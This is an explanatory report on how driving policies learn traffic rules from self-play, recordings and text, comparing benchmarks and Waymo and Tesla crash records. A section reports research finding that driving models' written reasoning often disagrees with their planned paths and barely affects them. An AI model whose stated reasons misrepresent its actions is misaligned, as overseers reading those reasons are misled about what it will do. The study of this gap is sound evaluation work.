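Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the rate of an imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving. The remaining collisions were also milder. With the human data, 2% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23% without it. Cars trained by self-play alone rushed because the training method gives more weight to rewards that arrive sooner. Cars trained with the added human data took longer, kept larger gaps and, in the team's videos, yielded more at intersections.

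The spiced policy did worse in the other columns. It left the road more than twice as often as plain self-play. Collisions that did not count as its fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%, perhaps because slower cars got in the way of replayed cars that could not brake.

The figure of thirty minutes also leaves out some of the human data. The self-play ran in up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which supplied the roads and the road users' start and end positions. At nine seconds each, 50,000 scenes amount to 125 hours of traffic. With only ten scenes, a spiced policy had an at-fault rate of about 14%. The method needs much less recorded steering and braking, but it still needs many real places to practise in.

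### Replayed drivers and legal fault

Replayed drivers do not react, so this is an incomplete test of yielding. If the policy edges forward in a way that would make a real driver slow down, the replayed driver keeps going and may hit it. The test measures only whether the policy can fit in with decisions people have already made.

Cornelisse and colleagues also selected the 200 scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often. In these scenes, self-play with 30 minutes of human driving had an at-fault rate of 2.6%, compared with 4.9% for plain self-play. When rule-based cars that do react replaced the recordings, the gap narrowed to 2.8% against 3.8%, which could be partly chance.

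"At fault" here does not mean legally at fault. A collision counts against the policy if the other vehicle was in front of the policy's car and the policy's car was moving towards it. If the policy pulls out of a side road without yielding and a car on the main road hits it in the side, the collision does not count against the policy, even though the policy's car would be legally at fault. If the roles are reversed, the collision counts against the policy, even though the other car should have waited. The fall from 2.1% to 0.7% is therefore good evidence that the policy drives into vehicles in front of it less often, but almost no evidence about whether it follows the legal rules of priority.

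The network's inputs limit what it could learn about priority. They include the car's own state, nearby road users, and the lanes, lines and edges of the road, but no signs or traffic lights. It might learn to wait where a small road meets a large one, but it could not distinguish a signed French roundabout from an old-style *rond-point* of the same shape.

An earlier method, *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025), anchors self-play to a much stronger model of human driving. The model was trained on a large set of Waymo recordings and sees the whole scene, while each self-play driver sees only its surroundings. *SPACER* also reverses the order of the two policies in Cornelisse's KL divergence, so it penalizes a policy mainly for doing what people rarely do rather than for rarely doing what people often do.

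Plain self-play scored 0.710 on a Waymo benchmark of realistic behaviour. Adding the anchor raised the score to 0.741, while the best imitation model in the comparison scored 0.766. The anchor's quality mattered surprisingly little, as a small anchor that scored only 0.64 still produced a policy that scored about 0.73. This fits the idea that the anchor mostly selects among solutions that self-play finds anyway.

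Chang and colleagues warn against reading too much into such scores. In one scene the recorded driver turned into a car park, and their policy lost points for driving straight on, although that was equally acceptable. The benchmark can also give a higher score to a simulated car that repeats a collision caused by sensor noise in the recording. A high score means that a policy resembles the recorded drivers, whether or not those drivers had priority.

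### Manoeuvres and priority

Self-play teaches manoeuvres well because a car that cannot perform them crashes or fails to arrive. GIGAFLOW's cars learned to merge from several lanes into one, and the Tartu policy turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 scenes where it started in the wrong one. Neither policy had seen any human driving. These results are strong evidence, at least in simulation, that a car can learn to negotiate a gap without human examples or a hand-written merging rule.

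Some legal rules may emerge in the same way because they help traffic flow. If entering cars always went first at a crowded roundabout, the circulating cars would stop and could block the exits. Self-play that rewards progress might therefore produce the modern rule that entering cars yield, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not report whether theirs did. Traffic flow gives cars no comparable reason to learn which of two similar roads has priority, or that the Étoile still follows the older rule that entering cars go first. That information has to come from a sign, a map, human examples or the reward.

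The reward could perhaps favour one order without fully defining yielding. In the yielding game, suppose B loses 100 points in a crash instead of 10, while A still loses 10. Both orders remain stable, but B now goes only if it estimates the chance that A will go at below 2%, instead of below 15%. During training, when neither car can predict the other well, this should push them towards "A goes first". The simulator would only need to record which car had crossed a stop line before the crash. None of these studies tried this, and it would not stop B from forcing A to brake hard.

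Human examples are the other candidate, and Sisask and colleagues suggest combining them with self-play. But half an hour of ordinary driving would rarely include a local custom. If a car ends up beside another at a narrowing roundabout once every 140 hours, as in the earlier example, a random half-hour has about a 0.4% chance of including such an encounter. Half an hour of clips chosen from that roundabout could include 200 of these encounters.

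Researchers could use the Tartu conflicts to test whether that is enough. They could give a spiced policy the stop lines as input, anchor it to recordings of people yielding at such lines, and run the 63 conflicts again. Then they could move each line from the side road to the main road, changing nothing else. If the order in which the cars went also reversed, the policy would have learned what the lines mean.

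## Tests of driving models that have also learned from text

The rule for who goes first is usually written in a traffic code, which is also data, so a driving policy could learn it from text as well as from recordings, maps and rewards. A model pretrained on web text has probably processed the German zipper rule many times, even if its driving recordings contain no German merge. If that text influenced its driving, the model could follow a rule it had never seen a driver apply.

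To follow a traffic rule, a model must know the rule, recognise from camera images that it applies, and then produce a path that complies. At a narrowing roundabout, recognising this means working out which lane ends and which car went through last. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and models answer written questions far better than they drive.

### From images and words to a path

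*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model called nuVLA. Its inputs are a driving instruction and pictures from eight cameras, taken now and one second earlier. One network converts the words and small patches of each picture into lists of numbers and processes them together. A second network uses the result to refine random noise into a path for the next five seconds. Other models, such as Poutine and AutoVLA, write the coordinates of the path as text.

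Many of these models also write a few sentences of reasoning before they plan. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models work this way, as Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, explain. At each step *k*, the path network updates the unfinished path *x* by

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ + Δ*t* · *v*(*x*ₖ, *t*ₖ, *C*),

where *v* is a learned direction of change, Δ*t* is the step size, and *C* is the context, which contains the images, the instruction and the written reasoning. The reasoning can therefore change the path, but nothing in the formula makes the path agree with it.

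Models learn to write such reasoning from examples. *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026) describes how the driverless-car company Motional built the nuReasoning dataset by selecting 20,000 clips of rare events, 105 hours in total, from 10,000 hours of data. Given the images, map data and the path the driver went on to take, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro described the scene, the decision and the reason for it. The labels also include ratings of alternative actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. Experts initially agreed with 85% of the decisions and 76% of the ratings, then corrected the labels. nuVLA learns to reproduce both this text and the driver's path.

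Gemini was shown what the driver did next, so its text justifies a known action. Huang and colleagues say that the labels do not recover the driver's intent. If a driver waited at a roundabout entry because of a phone call, the label may still give a circulating car as the reason.

### Driving-theory questions

In *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (2025), Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar turned the driver's handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, DC, into a test called DriveQA. It has 26,000 text questions and 448,000 questions about images, most of them from the CARLA simulator. *A Study of Situational Reasoning for Traffic Understanding* (2023) took its questions from state driving tests but left out those with pictures.

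OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 97% of the text questions about right of way and lane choice at intersections. When the question came with a picture of a T-junction or crossroads instead, it was right only 51% to 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It correctly answered about 94% of the questions about simulated traffic signs and 85% of those about signs in real photographs. It could usually identify a sign, but often could not work out from a picture which car had to yield.

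The 97% is somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o received relevant handbook passages with each question and had also drafted the questions, which people then checked. On a harder set of text questions, its overall accuracy fell from 92% to 79%. Training on DriveQA raised the accuracy of a model with only 2 billion parameters on the junction images from roughly chance level to between 74% and 87%.

These models date from 2024, so their scores are little evidence of what current models can do. The difference between text and images matters more, because a text question tells the model which car is on the main road, whereas a self-driving car has to work that out from images. DriveQA's junction images include no roundabouts. *DriveCombo* (2026) is closer to the narrowing roundabout in one respect, because each of its questions combines two to five traffic rules in a single scene.

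Huang and colleagues tested a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on rare events without extra training. It correctly answered 69% of multiple-choice questions about the scene's layout, 73% about movement, 55% about driving decisions and 38% about the risk of alternative actions. When a question asked for an object's coordinates, its answer was close enough only 2.4% of the time. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller open model, scored 93%, 92%, 78% and 83% on the same four kinds of multiple-choice questions after training on nuReasoning. Part of that advantage may come from learning how the annotators distinguish "suboptimal" from "unsafe". Still, general pretraining evidently did not teach Gemini to measure distances in a traffic scene, which drivers must judge when they enter a roundabout.

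Training on the driving theory in DriveQA improved planning only slightly. It cut one model's average planning error on nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, from 3.06 m to 2.71 m, and another's from 2.98 m to 2.91 m. Wei and colleagues describe nuScenes as mostly uneventful, with few signs, so better knowledge of the rules is unlikely to have caused the gain. Practice with pictures of traffic may explain it just as well.

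### Adapting a plan to the local code

Developers can give a model the local traffic code during the drive instead of relying on what it remembers. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, a system that does this. GPT-4 picks one or two keywords based on the current plan and a description of anything unexpected. LLaDA then finds the paragraphs of the local handbook that contain those keywords, and GPT-4 revises the plan to follow the rules in those paragraphs. In one example, a car in New York plans to turn right at a red light and another driver honks. The handbook forbids the turn, so the new plan is to wait.

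To test LLaDA, Li and colleagues trained a planner on recordings from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and had it plan paths for recordings from Boston, where traffic keeps right. With LLaDA's guidance, the planner's average distance from the human driver's path fell from 0.63 m to 0.62 m, and its collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. These differences are too small to show that the handbook helped. The planner also had little room to improve, since its paths were already close to the human driver's without LLaDA, probably because a three-second path mostly continues the car's current motion.

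Li and colleagues also asked 24 people to judge LLaDA's instructions in eight situations. In about 70% of their answers, they said the instruction strictly followed the local law. Text about left and right is easy to get wrong, and a caption in the paper wrongly assigns right-hand traffic to Singapore and left-hand traffic to California.

LLaDA was too slow to run while driving, and its advice depended on an accurate description of the scene. It also needed someone or something to notice that the situation was unusual. The cue in New York was a honk, but at the Étoile it is a missing yield sign, which a car might not notice until it had already failed to give way.

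### Rare events scored by people

Waymo's collection of rare situations, *WOD-E2E*, contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, about 22 hours in total. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* reports that such events make up less than 0.003% of daily driving, but its mileage figures imply a share about ten times higher. An automated search of 6.4 million miles found 6,888 miles that met the criteria, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what it found, which leaves 0.03%.

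For each scene, trained raters choose three possible five-second paths and score them from 0 to 10. They deduct two points for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency, and may deduct more when faults combine. A model's path then receives a rater feedback score based on the rated path it best matches:

score = *s* · 0.1^max(*m* − 1, 0),

where *s* is the raters' score for that path and *m* is the model's distance from it, divided by a tolerance. The final score averages the results at three and five seconds and cannot fall below 4. A path within the tolerance gets the full *s*, while one that misses even a perfect path by 1.4 times the tolerance at both moments gets the minimum.

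The tolerance is wide for a test of yielding. For a car approaching at 30 km/h, it is 3.4 m along the road after three seconds and 6.2 m after five. If the best-rated path stops at a yield line, a path that ends 6 m past the line, inside the roundabout, can earn the same score. The penalty for an illegal manoeuvre may also be only two points, so a path whose only fault is breaking a priority rule could still score 8, about what the leading systems average.

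Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026 but keeps the leaderboard open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. The table shows some of the best published results and, for comparison, AutoVLA's lower score.

| System | Uses a language model | Rater feedback score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adjusted reasoning | Yes | 8.135 |
| GGDriver | No | 8.110 |
| DriveMA | Yes | 8.079 |
| RAP (two models combined) | No | 8.043 |
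| Poutine | Yes | 7.986 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.557 |

*GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small image network with no language component. It proposes 64 paths and ranks them using details from the parts of the camera images that each path would pass through. A system can therefore reach a top score on Waymo's rare events without having learned from any text. This does not rule out a benefit from text, since Alpamayo 1.5 scored slightly higher even though Seo and Joa did not retrain its networks on Waymo's data. They only converted its inputs and outputs for Waymo's cars and trained a small controller that adjusts how strongly its reasoning affects its path.

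Plans with high scores can also contain serious mistakes. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared planned paths with the human driver's in 151 Waymo scenes and checked whether each plan added any of 32 kinds of danger taken from California's driver handbook. The researchers' own version of Poutine added at least one danger in 65% of scenes, and RAP did so in 51%. Among the paths with the highest rater feedback scores, 40% still added at least one. Poutine, which uses a language model, made priority faults in about 10% of scenes, compared with 12% for RAP, which does not use one. That is a difference of about three scenes.

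The annotators were told to flag every plausible danger, so these percentages are not crash rates. Waymo's own check is more favourable to its score. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* reports that, in simulations where other cars could react, the raters' favourite path was also the best one in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for the path closest to the recording. But that check covered only paths that people had rated, so it did not test how well the score works for a model's path several metres away from them.

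### Stated reasons and chosen paths

A model's knowledge of a yield rule does not help other drivers if the model writes that it will yield and then plans a path that does not. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this mismatch happens. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, has 1,000 rare scenarios, including accidents, roadworks, bad weather and overtaking at high speed. A classifier identifies the steering and acceleration actions stated in a model's reasoning and compares them with those in its planned path.

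The path score runs from 0 for a crash to 10 for a smooth path like the expert's. A path at the wrong speed gets up to 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction gets up to 4. The stated actions were scored by simulating them with a simple model of the car's motion. The last column gives the share of cases, leaving out ties, in which the stated actions scored higher than the path.

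| Model | Path score | Path matches every stated action | Stated actions score better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 38% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 46% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 | 33% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 39% | 61% |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39% | 80% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 50% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 | 30% | 85% |
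| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 86% |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 3% | 80% |

Full agreement is a strict standard, because a single mismatch counts as a failure. On average, between 50% and 77% of a model's stated actions matched its path. Even so, for most of the models, the stated manoeuvre was better than the planned one. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models reason adequately but are bad at turning words into coordinates. Having a conventional controller carry out the stated actions improved the scores of eight of the ten models but lowered those of the two Alpamayo models, which were the best planners.

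The scores also provide some support for pretraining on text. Three planners without written reasoning scored between 2.74 and 3.52, lower than most of the models in the table, including general-purpose models with no special training in driving. But the models also differ in size and in how much driving data they learned from, so pretraining on text may not explain the lower scores. AutoVLA, which writes out its reasoning, scored below two of the three planners.

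Wagner and colleagues tested whether the reasoning affects the path by hiding it from the part of the network that plans. Alpamayo 1.5's score rose slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81, and Alpamayo 2's barely changed. When they made the models write nonsense instead of reasoning, the paths remained mostly sensible. The planning part probably relies on the images directly. The stated reasons may therefore have little effect on the car's driving, so reading them may not show a developer whether it understands a yield rule.

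These tests were open-loop, and closed-loop results are less clear. Seo and Joa compute the direction of change twice, with and without the reasoning, and combine the two:

*v* = *v*_without + *w* · (*v*_with − *v*_without).

A weight *w* of 0 removes the influence of the reasoning, 1 leaves the model unchanged, and 2 doubles the influence. In 300 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives, Alpamayo 1.5 passed 243 without its reasoning and 252 with it. At-fault collisions fell from 21 to 13. A controller that chose *w* at every step passed 262 scenes with 7 at-fault collisions. With one run per scene, a difference of nine or ten passes could be due to chance. The fall from 21 collisions to 7 is stronger evidence that the reasoning is useful when a controller limits its influence.

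In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran SimLingo, which lost nearly a third of its success rate on Fail2Drive's changed routes, on 220 CARLA routes with and without written commentary. The commentary improved driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6%, and had no clear effect on the rest. Adding a network that decides when to write commentary raised overall success from 67% to 76%, but success at giving way stayed at 50%. BevAD, a planner without a language model, reached 77% at giving way. It has six cameras to SimLingo's one, but ORION, a language-based system also with six, reached only 30%. These scores are rough because the benchmark has only about five routes for each type of scenario.

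### What reasoning labels add

Written reasoning may help a driving model more during training than while it drives. Huang and colleagues trained versions of nuVLA on the same clips with different labels, and none of the versions wrote any reasoning while planning. Their planning was scored out of 100. Half of the quality part of the score depends on how closely the path resembles the human driver's, and collisions or leaving the road reduce the total. The version trained only on driving paths scored 65.0. Adding all three kinds of reasoning label, on layout, decisions and alternatives, raised the score to 73.1 and reduced the average distance from the human path from 1.94 m to 1.56 m.

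A version that wrote out its decision and reasons before planning scored 70.2, compared with 70.9 for the corresponding version that did not, and took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 24 m in 1.7 seconds, which is too far to go before responding to a driver who has just pulled out.

This is the best evidence here that learning from text improves planning, because the architecture, clips and driving paths stayed the same, but it is not evidence that a model learned traffic law by reading. Labels describing the scene's layout, with distances and speeds measured by lidar and other tools, raised the score to 70.6 on their own, almost as much as labels explaining the driver's decisions (70.9). Much of the benefit could therefore come from extra measurements expressed in words.

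The tests were also open-loop, so the replayed traffic could not make room for a merging car. KITScenes LongTail has the same limitation and focuses on scenes where the car must react to its surroundings rather than negotiate with other road users.

None of these experiments withheld a rule from the driving data, supplied it only as text, and tested in a closed loop whether the car obeyed it. LLaDA's Singapore-to-Boston test comes closest, but its result was too small to settle the question. A car could plausibly learn the zipper rule by reading it, but this hasn't been proven.

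### A traffic code as training data

Pretraining on a highway code counts as learning from data alone only if text counts as data. No engineer has to translate the rules into formulas, but lawmakers have already written them. Where the law's wording is vague, the model must still learn from recordings or practice how to apply it.

Reasoning labels involve more human input, because experts correct explanations of particular decisions. Even GGDriver, which uses no text, learned to rank its paths from scores based partly on traffic law, because raters deduct points for breaking it.

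A handbook that the car consults while driving is closer to a map than to training data. Engineers choose the handbook and update it, and a general model interprets it. When a rule changes, as it did for Swiss zipper merging, the new text is available before anyone can record drivers following the rule.

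## Crash records of deployed fleets

Almost all the tests described so far took place in simulators or on recorded scenes. A fleet on public roads meets real drivers who respond to it, but its crash rate reflects the whole service, including the maps, the safety checks and the staff who help the cars.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Companies must report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and Waymo counts the crashes it reports, regardless of fault.

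| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |

The intervals follow from Waymo's crash counts, about 3, 183 and 80, and treat the human rates as exact.

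Waymo calculated human crash rates from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where its cars drove, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where they drove most. It could not adjust for time of day, because human mileage is available only as an annual average. For injuries, it also raised the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and the difference would shrink from 82% to 74%. The human rates in the other two rows do not include this correction.

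Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. They used about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, a figure that still came from Waymo. They read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, rather than correcting the human figures. They answered yes or maybe for 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

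They also found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin and its rate of crashes with cyclists were slightly higher than the human rates, but these figures are based on two and three crashes respectively. Waymo's newer data show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin and 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven car is old, so the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested this with insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains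 little of the difference. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so none of these studies shows how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and they were in 15. A car that often pulled out in front of others would be very unlikely to have so few. But a car that yielded to everyone, even drivers who should have waited for it, might do just as well.

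Rear-end collisions fell much less, from an expected 169 injury crashes to 88. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the interval for that figure includes zero. Excessive caution might contribute to these crashes, as Peng and colleagues suspected of similar ones in California.

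### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and does not report them separately. In Teoh and colleagues' study, human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo had at most three, since its three crashes with serious injury or death include any fatal ones. A fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer about 15% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

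The expected number is probably also too high, because the human figures include driving on faster roads than Waymo mostly uses. Waymo has driven enough miles to draw conclusions about injuries, airbag deployments and, less precisely, serious injuries, but not about deaths.

### Tesla's driverless taxis

Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat who could intervene. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, and compared this with one every 500,000 miles for human drivers. By that measure, the robotaxis crashed more than eight times as often.

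This comparison is flawed because Tesla's figure comes from federal reports, which include minor contacts, while the human figure covers only crashes serious enough for a police report. Teoh and colleagues, who tried to avoid this mismatch, judged only 22% of older federal reports to be that serious. If the same share applied to Tesla, its rate would be about one crash per 260,000 miles, close to the one per 246,000 that they found for human drivers on city streets. Tesla's share is probably higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts in June 2025. Fourteen crashes are too few to show whether these supervised robotaxis were better or worse than human drivers.

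Tesla started removing the employees in January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of the company, counts 24 reported crashes of the driverless cars in nearly 2 million miles from then through September. That is about 12 per million miles, with a 95% interval from 8 to 18. Waymo had 797 reported crashes in six months, according to Infobae, and probably drove around 100 million miles in that time. Its rate would then be about 8 per million miles, so Tesla's could be twice as high or about the same.

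Tesla's October safety report listed no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, but Motorhead counts one driverless crash that put someone in hospital. Both numbers are low compared with the six or seven injury crashes expected in 2 million miles at the rate Waymo uses for human drivers in Austin.

But Tesla's cars drive mainly in limited areas at low speeds. In the 43 crash reports filed for its robotaxis, with and without an employee on board, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*. A human benchmark for the same streets would probably be lower too, but nobody has published one.

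### The claim of seven times fewer collisions

Tesla has far more miles with its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter* gives the company's figures for the distance driven per major collision:

| Who or what is driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with the system on, supervised by its driver | 5.1 million |
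| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features such as automatic braking | 2.3 million |
| Average US driver | 699,000 |

The factor of seven is the first figure divided by the last, but Reuters (2026) found that the two figures count different events. For its own cars, Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but for the average driver it counted crashes after which a vehicle was towed, many of them too mild to trigger an airbag. A former NHTSA statistician calculated for Reuters that this mismatch had inflated an earlier claim of "ten times safer" by a factor of about three. The same correction would reduce the factor of seven to a little over two.

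Comparing with manually driven Teslas avoids that error. It also avoids the age gap between Teslas, which average four years old, and other American cars, which average nearly thirteen. This comparison also gives a factor of about two. In Europe, Tesla reports 4.1 times fewer crashes with FSD Supervised than in its manually driven cars over 63 million miles (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*).

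Even these smaller factors may not be due to the software, because drivers choose when to switch it on. If they drive by hand in heavy traffic, in snow or through roadworks, the manual miles are harder. Tesla's *Article 39*, part of the company's case for approval in Europe, acknowledges that its fleet data do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, but the data do separate types of road. With the software on, Teslas had major collisions 69% less often than hand-driven Teslas on main urban roads, 50% less often on the roads that feed them, and 40% less often on local streets.

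The supervising driver also prevents crashes that would otherwise count against the system, for example by braking when the car is about to pull out in front of someone. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had watched clips in which drivers took over at the last second because the car had not recognised pedestrians at a crossing. Tesla counts a crash only if the system was on during the five seconds before it, while the federal reporting rule uses thirty seconds. Senator Markey's office (2026) adds that a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communications may never reach Tesla's database.

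Tesla argues that the system shouldn't be judged by its manoeuvres alone, because the attentive driver is part of the safety design. That is reasonable for a product with a driver, but it means the collision rates measure the person and the network together. Even billions of miles of such data can't show how well the network would drive alone.

### What the systems are made of

The three services with crash records combine learned driving with different aids.

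| | Waymo, driverless | Tesla, driverless | Tesla, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned part | A few large components, trained together | A modified version of the supervised software | A network trained to imitate good human driving |
| Main sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras | Eight cameras |
| Maps | Detailed maps made in advance | Navigation maps, and streets filmed and labelled before launch | Navigation maps |
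| Where it drives | Mapped areas of selected cities | Small zones, mostly at low speed | Wherever the driver switches it on |
| Human help | Remote staff who advise | Remote staff who can drive the car | A driver who must be ready to take over |

Waymo's driving is also aided by a separate layer that checks planned paths and an automated critic used in training. Wayve uses one large end-to-end network with a safety sub-system beside it, and depends less on preparation for each city. A crash record from driverless Wayve cars would therefore be better evidence about learning than Waymo's is. Wayve has driven in 500 cities without local training, which shows that its network can cope with new places but does not provide a crash rate.

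Tesla's robotaxis have no lidar or high-definition map, so they look closest to driving learned from data alone. But former employees told Reuters that for months before the Austin launch, Tesla filmed the streets of the service area, and staff labelled stop lights, signs and other features in the video. The Utah office that did much of this work doubled to about 300 people. Four former employees said such preparation was impossible on a broad scale.

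A network that learned Austin's streets from labelled video still learned them from data. But the preparation weakens the claim that a network trained on enough driving elsewhere could already handle Austin's streets.

### How remote assistance works

Waymo's remote staff give advice, which the car can accept or reject. The car still steers and brakes itself, Waymo wrote in a letter to Senator Ed Markey in February 2026. According to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*, the letter described one exception, in which a trained employee can move a blocked car at up to 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, to clear a lane. Waymo said nobody had used this tool outside training.

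Tesla's remote staff can drive its robotaxis, and Motorhead found five reports of crashes that happened while they were doing so. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. In Dallas, for example, a car stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and the operator who took over hit the SUV at 0.4 mph. Another robotaxi hit a tree stump in Houston in May, which does not fit Elluswamy's statement in July that the incidents reported for Tesla's driverless cars involved others hitting them while they were stationary (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

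Remote advice is unlikely to explain Waymo's low crash rate at intersections. If another driver runs a red light, the car has a second or two to react, which is too little time for a remote adviser to open a video feed, understand the scene and help. The car must have avoided most of those crashes using its own sensors and software.

Advice matters more when the car can stop and wait, as it can in many rare situations, such as encountering a burning vehicle, a police officer's unfamiliar gesture or a blocked road. A policy that can't interpret any of these situations, but detects that it can't, stops safely and requests advice, could have the same injury rate as one that interprets them all correctly. The first policy would cause more stops and delays, which crash counts don't include.

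### Rules a car can break without crashing

A crash count also misses most failures to yield, because other drivers usually brake. Suppose Waymo's cars always went first at a narrowing roundabout when they should have waited. Assume, as before, that two cars arrive there side by side once every 140 hours of driving, or every 2,100 miles at 15 mph. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would break the rule about 129,000 times.

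If one breach in 10,000 led to an injury, there would be 13 extra injury crashes. They would raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, which is still within its 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.78. A commuter who used that roundabout might notice the fault within a week, but an analyst could not detect it from the total alone.

US federal crash data also leave out most traffic violations. A car that passes a stopped school bus appears in the data only if it hits something. Senator Markey's office has asked NHTSA to make companies report such violations, along with how many miles their cars drive.

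Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities suggest how often a car can drive incorrectly without crashing. Its supervised system failed about 77 of 6,974 roundabout tests, a pass rate of 98.9%, and Tesla reports no safety-critical event in any of the tests. At that rate, a commuter who drives through two roundabouts a day would see a failure about every six weeks but might never see a crash.

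### How much of the record is due to data

Waymo's record shows that a system whose driving is largely learned can have far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the city streets where it operates.

The crash record does not show how safely the learned part would drive alone, because lidar, detailed maps and the checking layer can each prevent crashes that more training data might also have prevented. Waymo's trials of purely end-to-end designs suggest that these aids matter, but the company has not published crash rates for those designs. Measuring the difference on the road would require running driverless cars without the aids, which would be hard to justify.

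Companies could narrow the question without taking that risk by publishing how often the checking layer rejects the network's plan and how often cars request help from remote staff, sorted by type of situation. If cars often needed help with temporary lane closures but almost never where two lanes become one, that would be evidence that the system had learned to merge, at least well enough not to get stuck. Someone would still have to watch the merges to find out whether the cars took their turn.

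## Case reports: traffic rules that deployed cars broke

Crash statistics leave out most traffic violations, but police, school districts and regulators document some individual cases. The most complete record is of violations by Waymo's cars around school buses, because cameras on the buses filmed the cars and US law required Waymo to explain the fault in a public filing.

### The rule for school buses

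In every US state, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading on a two-lane road without a median. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) explains that state laws differ for roads with four lanes or a median. In Texas, drivers must stop on wider roads too, unless a barrier or a strip of land separates the two directions. They may go on once the bus moves off, its driver waves them on, or its red lights stop flashing. The bus also swings out a stop sign, called the stop arm, on its left side.

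Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the company's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. So a shortage of examples is not the obvious explanation for what happened, although some combinations of bus, road and lights may still be rare.

### Atlanta, Austin and the recall

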